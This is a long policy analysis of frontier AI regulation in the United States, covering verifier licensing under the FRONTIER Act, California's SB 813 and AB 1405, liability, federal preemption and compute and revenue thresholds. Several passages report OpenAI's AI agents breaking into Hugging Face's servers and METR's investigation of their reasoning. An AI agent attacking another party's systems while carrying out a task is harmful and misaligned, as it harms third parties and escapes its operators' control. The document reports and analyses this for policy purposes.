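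Anthropic's conduct is evidence both for and against the need for binding duties. According to Parekh, the company has postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models. Competition therefore does not rule out expensive caution. But the company's voluntary waiting period before using a new model to improve later ones is only 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei wants in law. One would expect this of a company that will accept a long delay only if its rivals must too. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei's plan to slowing a car slightly in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop.

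Supporters of binding duties and people who favor transparency first agree that developers know the most about their own models. The Hugging Face investigation supports this, since everything METR learned about the agents' reasoning came from data that OpenAI chose to share. This is a strong reason to require incident reports and outside access, but it does not by itself show that officials should decide which models a company may train.

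### Whether officials can judge

Officials may be badly placed to overrule developers if only the developers understand their models. METR's investigators were specialists with more than a thousand full transcripts and about $400,000 of free computing credits. They still had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they described as often unreliable, and they never learned why a large share of the attacking agents stopped at once. A state office with fewer experts could easily block a safe model or approve a dangerous one.

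One reply is that most of the proposed duties do not require an official to understand the model first. Under SB 1047, developers would have assessed their own models, and the June version let the attorney general seek an injunction or a shutdown only after harm or when there was an imminent threat to public safety. An ordinary investigator can also establish that a company failed to run a test it had promised or to report a break-in.

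Officials can also acquire expertise. The June version of SB 1047 reserved three of the five seats on its oversight board for people from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, and would have charged developers fees to pay for the work. Some of what officials lack is access, which a law could give them. AB 1 and Amodei's outline would both place evaluators inside the companies. METR's investigators significantly expanded and revised their report after OpenAI twice invited them back and gave them fuller data, which suggests that access makes a large difference.

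These replies work well for reporting duties, inspections and emergency powers. An official doesn't need a theory of machine learning to see that a company's agents are attacking another company's servers. The replies work less well for Amodei's fifth item, which requires someone to decide whether a model's safety has improved enough to match its new capabilities, because no accepted measure of that exists. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks governments will probably try to control the pace of AI anyway, but warns that "no one knows what that means" and that policymakers may adopt a flawed version if nobody works out a better one first.

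## The case for licensed private verifiers

Some lawmakers and scholars want private organizations, rather than officials or developers, to judge the safety of frontier models. Government would set the goal and license these organizations to decide whether a developer meets it. Each developer would have to hire one, and the organizations would compete for its business.

### Regulatory markets

In her 2017 book *Rules for a Flat World*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed this arrangement for the economy in general. She and Jack Clark, now at Anthropic, applied it to AI in a December 2019 preprint. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) gives the current version of the argument.

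They see two deficits in existing approaches. The technical deficit is that legislatures and agencies struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones fast enough. Governments have mostly responded by leaving the details to standards bodies outside government. This creates a democratic deficit, because private bodies do not answer to voters, and how much risk to accept in return for faster innovation is a political choice.

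A regulatory market would work in four steps:

1. Government sets a required outcome. It may be a number, such as how often a bank's systems approve fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for licenses by showing that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. The law requires companies to buy regulatory services from a licensed regulator.
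4. Government audits the regulators' results and sets rules that keep them competitive and honest.

A private regulator could write rules, monitor its clients and penalize violations. It could also invent tools, such as software that continuously samples a bank's transactions and checks how the bank's AI handled them. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to lead private regulators to invest in such tools, which they think governments are unlikely to build. They add that private regulation will not suit every circumstance.

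Both authors have had ties to companies that such a scheme would regulate. The 2023 version of the paper lists Hadfield's affiliation with OpenAI and Clark's with Anthropic.

### Fathom, King and OpenAI

Dean Ball, an adviser on the California report, argued for a similar scheme called "private governance". According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation. Fathom has promoted it in several states and welcomed the FRONTIER Act as the most complete federal version so far.

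Like supporters of transparency, Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, worries that detailed rules would soon be out of date, and favors a competitive market of verifiers. The FRONTIER Act sets one public standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and leaves the methods to the verifiers. In principle, they would compete over how to test a developer's safeguards, while the required level of safety stayed the same for everyone.

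Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, adds that the model may stop being the right thing to regulate if most of the danger comes from how customers adapt it. Private verifiers could change their methods without waiting for Congress. King also expects them to attract people a government office might not, including former engineers from AI companies and veterans of the insurance industry.

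King wants government to keep its own expertise. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST, already develops tests for advanced models. The discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have given CAISI a role in the verification system and authorized $100 million a year for it through fiscal year 2029. King thinks Congress should fund CAISI heavily even if the center has no regulatory role, so that officials and verifiers can draw on shared, respected methods.

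OpenAI endorsed part of this program on 9 September 2026, when Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, backed California's SB 813 and AB 1405 in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Lehane wrote that the company would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments. Lehane also acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the bills it now backed, and attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities.

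At a meeting with lawmakers six days later, Lehane expressed support for the FRONTIER Act's verification requirement. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment. OpenAI endorsed only parts of the bill.

OpenAI's endorsement of the federal FRONTIER Act means more than its endorsements of California's SB 813 and AB 1405. The California legislature had already passed both bills when OpenAI endorsed them, and SB 813 does not require OpenAI to hire a verifier. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers, presumably including OpenAI, to open their internal records to an outside body.

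### How the FRONTIER Act would license verifiers

The U.S. House of Representatives bill gives the licensing job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to issue the detailed regulations. An applicant for a license would then submit a plan covering:

- the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use to assess a developer
- how it would prescribe corrective action and check that the developer had taken it
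- how it would keep its methods up to date
- any subcontractors, and the technical qualifications of its staff and theirs

Before granting a license, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant has shown its independence from the AI industry. The Under Secretary must also find that "every element" of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", a standard that weighs a model's expected benefits against its risks. Expert panels would advise on these decisions.

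A licensed verifier would assess a very large developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, including those for models it uses only internally. This goes beyond the yearly audit that the bill separately requires, which checks whether a developer has followed its own framework.

The developer must give the verifier timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It may impose security rules, but only ones narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The verifier must describe any material limit on its access in its report.

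The verifier must report at least every six months, and each report starts a fixed sequence:

| Deadline after the report arrives | Step |
|---|---|
| Same day | The Under Secretary receives the report at the same time as the developer |
| 14 days | The developer tells the verifier what it has done or will do about the recommendations |
| 7 days after that response | The verifier gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
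| 30 days | The developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report |

If new information undermines an earlier favorable finding, the verifier has seven days to file a supplemental report. If it decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order.

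An attack like the one on Hugging Face probably would not have triggered the 72-hour referral, because nothing METR found suggested a catastrophe. The bill would still have changed the investigation that followed. METR needed OpenAI's invitation, but under the bill the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment after a critical safety incident, and the verifier would have a legal right to the records.

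Under the bill, the Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's license on certain findings, including that its plan was materially misleading, that it seriously departed from the plan, that it lost its independence, or that new technology had made its methods obsolete. A verifier would also lose its license if models it had verified failed to reach the acceptable level of mitigation, even if no disaster had occurred.

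A verifier has a defense if it can show that it identified the weakness in a report, that it recommended adequate corrections, and that the failure came from the developer's refusal to make them. Suppose a verifier reports that a developer's weights are poorly protected and recommends stronger access controls, but the developer does nothing and a thief takes the weights. The verifier keeps its license if those controls would have been adequate, but a vague warning or a partial fix would not be enough.

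This gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems in writing, but much less power to make a developer act on them. The bill penalizes a developer for denying access or failing to respond to a report, but not for rejecting a recommendation. However, the Under Secretary's regulations must address circumstances "mandating corrective action". Fathom, which otherwise supports the bill, wants government to have more tools for closing gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

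### What the states have set up

California's SB 813 originally offered developers a much larger reward. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the bill would have let the attorney general designate private certifiers, then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations. Certification would have protected an AI product's makers and users from most lawsuits over injury or property damage.

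That protection shrank as the bill moved through the legislature. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the weaker May 2025 version, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the digests of later versions.

| Version | Who would choose the verifiers | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Certification is a defense to any claim except one for intentional misconduct |
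| May 2025 | Attorney general | The court presumes that a certified product's developer took reasonable care, unless the evidence shows otherwise |
| January 2026 | A new state commission on AI standards and safety | No presumption |
| September 2026 (enacted) | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case |

To illustrate the danger of the March version, the Senate Judiciary Committee described a hypothetical company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. A pedestrian dies, and the family cannot sue the company or the software's developer. The May version would have protected only the developer, and the family could have challenged that protection with evidence of carelessness. Under the enacted law, a developer can point to an audit that followed a recognized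 standard, and the court decides how much weight to give it. Consumer Attorneys of California had argued that courts could already consider such evidence without special protection for developers.

The enacted law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to hire an IVO. By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must write the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending an IVO. The working groups that advise the agency must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the result of the assessment.

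Sen. McNerney's office calls this a "voluntary flexible framework". Developers have no duty to hire a verifier and get no legal protection if they do, so their main reason to volunteer is to gain the trust of customers and government buyers. The Senate Judiciary Committee thought in 2025 that this might be enough incentive. Any IVOs that form could also carry out assessments that other laws require.

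AB 1405 regulates auditors more directly. From 1 January 2029, anyone auditing an AI company's compliance with state law must be on its register. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors may not take on work if a financial or employment tie would impair their independence, and the public can report misconduct. The state can strike an offender from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. The final law bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a client only while the audit is under way, whereas an earlier version barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards.

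Newsom signed both bills on 9 September, citing "recent incidents" (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*).

Virginia's HB 797 also lost most of its original content. The introduced version would have had the state's information technology agency license IVOs, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) instead orders a study, due by 1 November 2026, of whether an IVO framework is feasible. The commission has to examine a licensing scheme only if it first recommends such a framework. Connecticut went further with a pilot program for up to five IVOs. AI Frontiers reports that their certification would help a company in court but not shield it completely.

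### Competing to be lenient

Critics most often object that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. The Senate Judiciary Committee warned of "a race to the bottom" in which certifiers lower their standards to attract clients. King argues that reputation would protect quality, since no developer wants a slow or incompetent verifier. But a developer might prefer a competent verifier that rarely finds fault, so a reputation for leniency could attract clients as easily as one for rigor.

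Hadfield and Clark anticipated the problem and made government responsible for solving it. They wrote that competition requires a "formal, publicized procedure for regulating the regulator" (quoted in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What are regulatory markets?*, 2020). The FRONTIER Act uses licensing as that procedure. A verifier can lose its license for poor work, which should deter leniency as long as officials can recognize poor work.

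Banks process transactions constantly, so a government can usually soon compare how much fraud different regulators let through. Catastrophes are too rare for that kind of comparison. Suppose a careless verifier oversees five AI developers and leaves each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. There is still a 95 percent chance that none of them causes one in ten years. If a more careful verifier cut each developer's yearly risk to 1 in 10,000, that chance would be 99.5 percent, so a decade of results would barely distinguish the two verifiers.

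The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this difficulty by judging verifiers on the adequacy of the safeguards they approve. The Under Secretary could also order a fresh assessment to check a verifier's findings. But government officials must then decide whether safeguards are adequate, which is the judgment private verifiers were supposed to supply. This is easier than assessing every new model, because officials would review a few verifiers and could concentrate on doubtful cases. They would still need the kind of technical staff that King wants at CAISI.

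The bill would also make a licensed verifier immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless a victim proves by clear and convincing evidence that the verifier's willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Immunity may persuade cautious firms to enter a market where one mistake could otherwise bankrupt them, but it leaves losing the license and damage to the firm's reputation as the main penalties for careless work.

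AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk has to pay for the mistake, so it has a more direct reason to assess that risk carefully than a verifier with legal immunity does. But insurers would have just as little experience of AI catastrophes to base their prices on, and the largest losses could exceed what any of them can pay.

### A market with few sellers and few buyers

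Fathom, the sponsor of SB 813, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2025 that probably only a handful of organizations, including itself, were qualified to become certifiers under the bill. A coalition of consumer and children's groups doubted that any organization in the country other than Fathom could qualify. Fathom says it takes no money from corporations, including AI developers, but an organization that helps write the rules for a market it hopes to enter still has a conflict of interest.

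Having few verifiers also makes it harder to discipline them. If only two exist and the Under Secretary revokes one's license, the other must take on every developer or some will have no verifier. Officials might tolerate mediocre work to avoid that. Verifiers would also have few clients, because only the largest developers must hire one. A verifier with two clients could lose half its income by offending one of them.

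To allow for a slow start, the FRONTIER Act would not require developers to hire a verifier until at least a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for a client. Verifiers could subcontract specialized work but would remain responsible for it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, would report each year on how many verifiers exist, whether they can meet demand, what keeps others out of the market and how independent they are. Its first report would be due before any developer had to hire a verifier, early enough for Congress to adjust the law.

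Having more verifiers will not necessarily make them more independent. King hopes to recruit former AI company engineers, but the bill requires independence from the industry they worked in. When SB 813 was before the Senate, the trade group TechNet made the opposite complaint, that excluding the industry from standard-setting would produce impractical rules. It wanted California to rely on established international standards bodies instead.

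### Public authority in private hands

The coalition that opposed SB 813 also objected to privatizing regulatory power over such an important industry. The original bill justified much of that concern. It required the attorney general to judge whether a certifier's plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk" but set no clear criteria, and it barred the attorney general from modifying the plan. The attorney general also had to designate at least one certifier, apparently even if no applicant was good enough. A certifier's approval would have limited an injured person's right to sue.

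A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill as a "third way" in which independent specialists would set standards but remain accountable to government leaders. The later texts fit that description better. California's enacted law gives verifiers no power over developers or victims. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier can inspect, recommend and report, but only the Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model under the bill's emergency powers. Hadfield and Clark's original scheme would have given private regulators more authority than either text, including the power to penalize their clients.

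Verifiers under the federal bill would still make partly political decisions. Congress would set the general standard, but the verifier would decide in each case whether a model's benefits justify its remaining risk. That is close to the choice about risk and innovation that Hadfield and Clark wanted to keep in public hands. The Under Secretary could keep more of that choice public by writing detailed minimum requirements for assessments, but this would remove some of the flexibility that Fathom and King value.

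## The case for one light national rule, or for ordinary law alone

Some opponents of state frontier laws would leave AI developers under the tort, consumer and criminal law that governs every other business, and address harm after it occurs. Others accept a few special duties but want Congress to set them for the whole country. Representative Jay Obernolte has backed both approaches. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, says Obernolte supported a 2025 proposal to replace state laws aimed at AI with "essentially nothing". Obernolte now co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, which would impose substantial duties of its own.

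### The objection to special duties

The Chamber of Progress, one of the trade associations that fought SB 1047 in 2024, also opposed SB 53 a year later, although SB 53 had no duty of care, audits or shutdown requirement. It evidently objected to more than the strictest parts of the 2024 bill.

Officials in the Trump administration made a broader case against AI regulation. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive rules might "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that in October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that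 was hurting startups.

Sacks's charge of "regulatory capture" rests on fixed costs. Suppose safety staff, audits and paperwork cost every covered developer $20 million a year. That would be 0.03 percent of revenue for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August 2026, and 4 percent for a company with $500 million in revenue, the level at which California's heavier duties begin. A startup with $100 million in revenue would pay 20 percent if those duties applied to it, but they do not. The charge is therefore strongest for companies just above the $500 million threshold.

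Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the largest developers and help smaller ones. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but attributed this to the computing power that large models need (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*).

Small firms have a better complaint about some other AI laws. California's AB 2013 requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). A national law could remove that burden without changing the duties of frontier developers.

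Sacks also fears for open models, whose weights anyone can download. In August 2026 he called proposed safety standards a "Trojan horse", according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). He expected them to start under an industry body like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, and eventually become mandatory. Shutdown duties are especially hard for open developers to meet, because nobody can recall a model that strangers have already copied. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open models but address their specific risks. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry users can customize downloaded models until few guardrails remain.

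Sacks also objects that a federal regulator would cause delays, becoming "a DMV for AI" where models wait for approval while Chinese developers carry on. Kahn answers that China already has stricter rules than the United States on data labeling and AI-generated content, and that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety law. Neither comparison does much to answer the objection, because labeling rules do not delay a model's release and opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model.

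A better answer to Sacks's warning is that few of the proposals would create such a queue. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act let developers release models without prior approval. Even a mandatory government test can have a time limit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework in which federal evaluators would test each model before release but could not block its release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed a deadline. The warning does apply to Amodei's own plan, which would let government or licensed testers block a release.

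The argument that special duties are premature was stronger in 2024, when even SB 1047's supporters conceded that no existing model could cause the disasters it listed. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's servers. The Trump administration has also partly changed its approach, a shift Bullock traces to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. The White House later ordered a voluntary program for testing such abilities before release. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that President Trump still opposed regulation in mid-September.

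### What ordinary law can and cannot do

Existing law covers much of what an AI developer might do wrong. A person injured by a company can sue for negligence if the company was careless, or for product liability if its product was defective. Consumer law forbids deceiving customers, and criminal law punishes hacking, fraud and extortion. Trahan's office lists product liability, civil rights, labor, copyright and privacy law among the protections an earlier federal draft would have left in place.

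Unlike the frontier statutes, ordinary law applies to developers of any size and does not depend on a legislature's list of disasters. For example, a power company could sue a careless developer over an attack that caused $700 million in damage, which is below SB 53's threshold. Liability also means that officials don't have to predict which safeguards a new model will need, because the developer chooses them and pays damages if a bad choice causes harm.

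That last advantage weakens when a developer cannot pay for all the harm it causes, and its victims also go without full compensation. If a company worth $50 billion caused a $1 trillion disaster, victims could recover at most 5 cents from it for each dollar they lost. They would probably get less, because the company's lenders may be paid first and lawyers will take fees. Insurance could pay some of the remaining $950 billion, but probably not all of it.

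Causation can also be hard to prove. Suppose a group kills hundreds of people with a pathogen after consulting two AI models, several published papers and a former laboratory technician. To hold one developer liable, the victims' families would usually have to show that the deaths would not have happened without its carelessness. The developer could answer that the group would have found the same help elsewhere, and that the killers' own choices broke the causal link between the company and the deaths. Much of the evidence would be in the developer's logs. A frontier law that required developers to keep and report such records would make the lawsuit easier to bring, so frontier laws and ordinary liability can support each other.

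Lawsuits also take time. Most US states did not reach their main settlement with the tobacco companies until 1998, more than 40 years after strong evidence appeared that smoking was harmful. Developers now release new models within months of each other, so a court may rule on one model after several successors are already in use. A court can sometimes order a company to stop before anyone is hurt, but only if someone outside the company learns of the danger and brings a case.

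Liability is still useful. The Institute for Security and Technology treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption, as a backstop for other safety duties. Bullock expects "the uncertain prospect" of a lawsuit to be the main thing deterring developers in Illinois from hiring auditors who approve everything. But liability is least reliable for the rare, enormous losses that frontier laws address.

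Under ordinary law alone, the government could still intervene in developers' decisions. On 12 June 2026 the administration used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Bullock writes that, in practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public altogether. He doubts that the government had sound legal authority and notes that the company got no due process. A developer that wants predictable treatment therefore has some reason to prefer a statute, even one with new duties.

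### Whether the state laws conflict

Supporters of a national rule say that companies face requirements that differ from state to state. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, praised its "clear, uniform" standards in the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office and contrasted them with a fifty-state patchwork.

Incident reporting is a fair test of the case for one national rule, because the three state laws set different deadlines. California allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. New York's period starts when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to Governor Hochul's signing memo, as reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption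 Debate*.

If a developer discovers an incident on 1 March and decides on 3 March that it meets the legal definition, its report is due in New York on 6 March and in California on 16 March. The company can satisfy all three states by reporting to each within 72 hours of discovery, or sooner when lives are at imminent risk. It has to send extra reports, but no state requires anything that another forbids.

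Most of the other differences also add duties that don't conflict with one another. Only Illinois requires a yearly audit. Unlike California, New York and Illinois require large developers to keep ownership and business information on file with the state. Bullock calls the three laws' transparency provisions "substantially identical". If California passed AB 1, developers would work to its 24-hour deadline.

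A more serious complaint is that the strictest large state can end up setting the standard for people who have no vote there, because a developer is unlikely to run separate safety programs for California and Texas. Critics who accept this may still think a strict standard is better than none, but the complaint is still a reason to want Congress to set the standard.

Bullock adds a practical argument for federal law. The US government has far more staff, money and experience with technical rulemaking than any state, and the Illinois law does not expressly let officials write detailed audit rules. Those resources help only if the government uses them, and Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary whose department would run the federal program, has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns.

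### The fight over preemption

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium's sponsors had already offered to cut it from ten years to five. By November, Republicans were circulating new language to block enforcement of state AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025).

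President Trump then tried to act without Congress. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order cannot itself repeal a state law, so the plan depends on courts and on pressure such as withholding federal money. Davis Wright Tremaine describes three possible legal arguments:

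- Some state laws against bias force AI models to give false answers.
- Duties to publish safety frameworks compel companies to speak, contrary to the First Amendment.
- State rules burden interstate commerce by dictating how a developer manages its model everywhere.

The argument about false answers hardly applies to the frontier laws, which are not about bias. The First Amendment argument is more relevant, because much of what those laws require is disclosure.

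Congress has since considered narrower forms of preemption.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Laws that limit, restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions | Ten years, later five |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" the development of any AI model | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting | The sponsors' summary gives no end date |
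| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | None; states could go further | Not applicable |

A 2025 House bill, whose text is on congress.wiki, recommended that any preemption be limited in time and clear in scope. The June 2026 draft from Obernolte and Trahan had a time limit, but its scope was disputed from the start. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws and preempt others, including AB 2013 and part of California's law on watermarking AI content. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft did not distinguish between laws it would federalize and laws it would preempt.

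Bullock argued that the draft would reach much further than the three frontier laws. The draft defined development to include training a model, fine-tuning it and deciding whether it was safe enough to deploy. Courts would probably judge a state law by its practical effect rather than its label. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, for instance, the Supreme Court overturned a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses in a way that federal law didn't allow the state to do.

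By the same reasoning, the draft would preempt a state law on the sale of chatbots if a company could comply only by retraining the model. Bullock thought it might preempt Idaho's child safety law for chatbots for that reason. It would almost certainly preempt Texas's ban on developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material, because that ban regulates development directly. Bullock was more concerned about the stronger laws that states might otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029. He called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good.

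Others reacted more harshly. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group ran ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Labor unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry groups opposed the draft too. Carson's group would still accept a narrow form of preemption on certain conditions, according to its policy framework.

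The FRONTIER Act addressed much of this criticism. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Section 9 covers only subjects that the bill itself regulates. It preserves generally applicable laws, laws protecting minors, rules for companies that deploy AI, and states' rules for their own purchases and use of AI. The summary is less clear about existing state laws. It refers to "new" obligations, but its examples of what the section targets are three statutes that states have already enacted.

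Section 9 could also have the odd effect of blocking milder measures in California's latest bills but not stricter ones. It would probably block AB 1's faster incident reports and might block its embedded evaluators, since they resemble outside verification. SB 11's moratorium on development and SB 27's limits on computing power for AI research fall outside the three subjects that the summary lists, although a court might still find that they conflicted with the federal scheme.

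In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor, pressed for a September markup, when a committee amends a bill and votes on it. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that he also wanted to add language on containing AI models after the Hugging Face attack. The bill remains in committee. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released their outline the same day. Congress had passed neither proposal by early December.

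## Who is covered: compute, revenue and spending limits

A law that requires disclosure, safeguards or outside checks has to define which companies it covers. Lawmakers have mostly done this with three measures: the number of computing operations a developer uses in training, its revenue, and its spending on AI. Each is a proxy for something harder to measure. The choice of measure hardly affects the biggest companies, which exceed every limit, but it determines whether the law covers a rich laboratory with few customers or a company that builds strong models cheaply.

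### What each limit stands for

Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible limits into four kinds. A limit can apply to the developer (its staff or revenue), the resources used to build a model (money or computation), the model (its score on a hacking test, for example) or the model's impact (how many people use it). Other fields of law use all four. US workplace safety rules excuse businesses with ten or fewer employees from some record-keeping, and the EU puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

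They advise lawmakers to start with the quantity that best matches the rule's purpose. For a law about catastrophic misuse, that would be a test of dangerous capabilities. But some duties, such as securing the weights against theft, have to begin before there is a model to test. A developer can already estimate training compute while drawing up the budget.

Training compute is a proxy for capability, because models with more parameters and training data have generally been more capable. Revenue is a proxy for a company's ability to pay for compliance and, loosely, for how widely people use its products. Spending on AI development shows how hard a company is trying to reach the frontier, whether the money comes from customers or investors.

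### Estimating training compute

A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, the word fragments from which a language model learns:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the model's prediction takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter then takes about four more.

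A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is 20 percent over the American limit. With 15 trillion tokens, the total would be 9 × 10^25, or 10 percent under it. If the developer then used 2 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and the model would count as a frontier model.

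A model's total number of parameters is not enough to determine whether its training exceeds a compute limit. Many large models are sparse, meaning that they use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. If the 1-trillion-parameter model used 100 billion of them per token, training it on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is slightly above the EU's limit but only about an eighth of the American one.

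The formula fits later training less well. In reinforcement learning, a model may generate thousands of attempted answers for every one it learns from, and generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token instead of six. Developers also train models on text written by other models, and the American definitions don't specify whether a developer must count the computation used to produce it.

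### The limits side by side

| Law or bill | Training compute | Money |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations, or at least 3 × 10^25 to fine-tune a covered model | Compute worth more than $100 million, or more than $10 million for fine-tuning |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | No limit |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | More than 10^26, or distillation from such a model | Compute costing more than $100 million, or more than $5 million for a distilled model; the developer must also have spent over $100 million in total on compute for frontier models |
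| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | For the heavier duties, revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | A separate class of large developers, on the California template |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | More than 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | More than 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending |
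| AB 1 | Frontier developers, as in SB 53 | For the heaviest duties, more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development |

The California Legislature's SB 1047 would have covered a model only if its training exceeded both a compute limit of 10^26 operations and a cost limit of $100 million. Developers would have calculated the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training, so a company that owned its chips could not have got below the limit by using a lower internal price. If 10^18 operations cost $1, a run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million. If that price fell to 50 cents, a model would need more than 2 × 10^26 operations to be covered. The cost limit would therefore have raised the effective compute limit as computing got cheaper, without any official deciding that this was safe.

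Under SB 1047, anyone who fine-tuned someone else's covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, also became the developer of a new covered model. SB 53 has no equivalent rule. According to the text on AGORA, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more computation than the limit. A company that downloads an open frontier model and retrains it with 3 × 10^25 operations apparently has no duties under SB 53.

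The first version of New York's RAISE Act had a rule for distillation, which an earlier print from the New York State Senate defines as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. In the version that passed, a distilled model counted as a frontier model if the compute for it cost more than $5 million. The 2026 amendment dropped this rule. It also replaced the compute-spending test with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York still exempts accredited universities doing academic research, but California does not.

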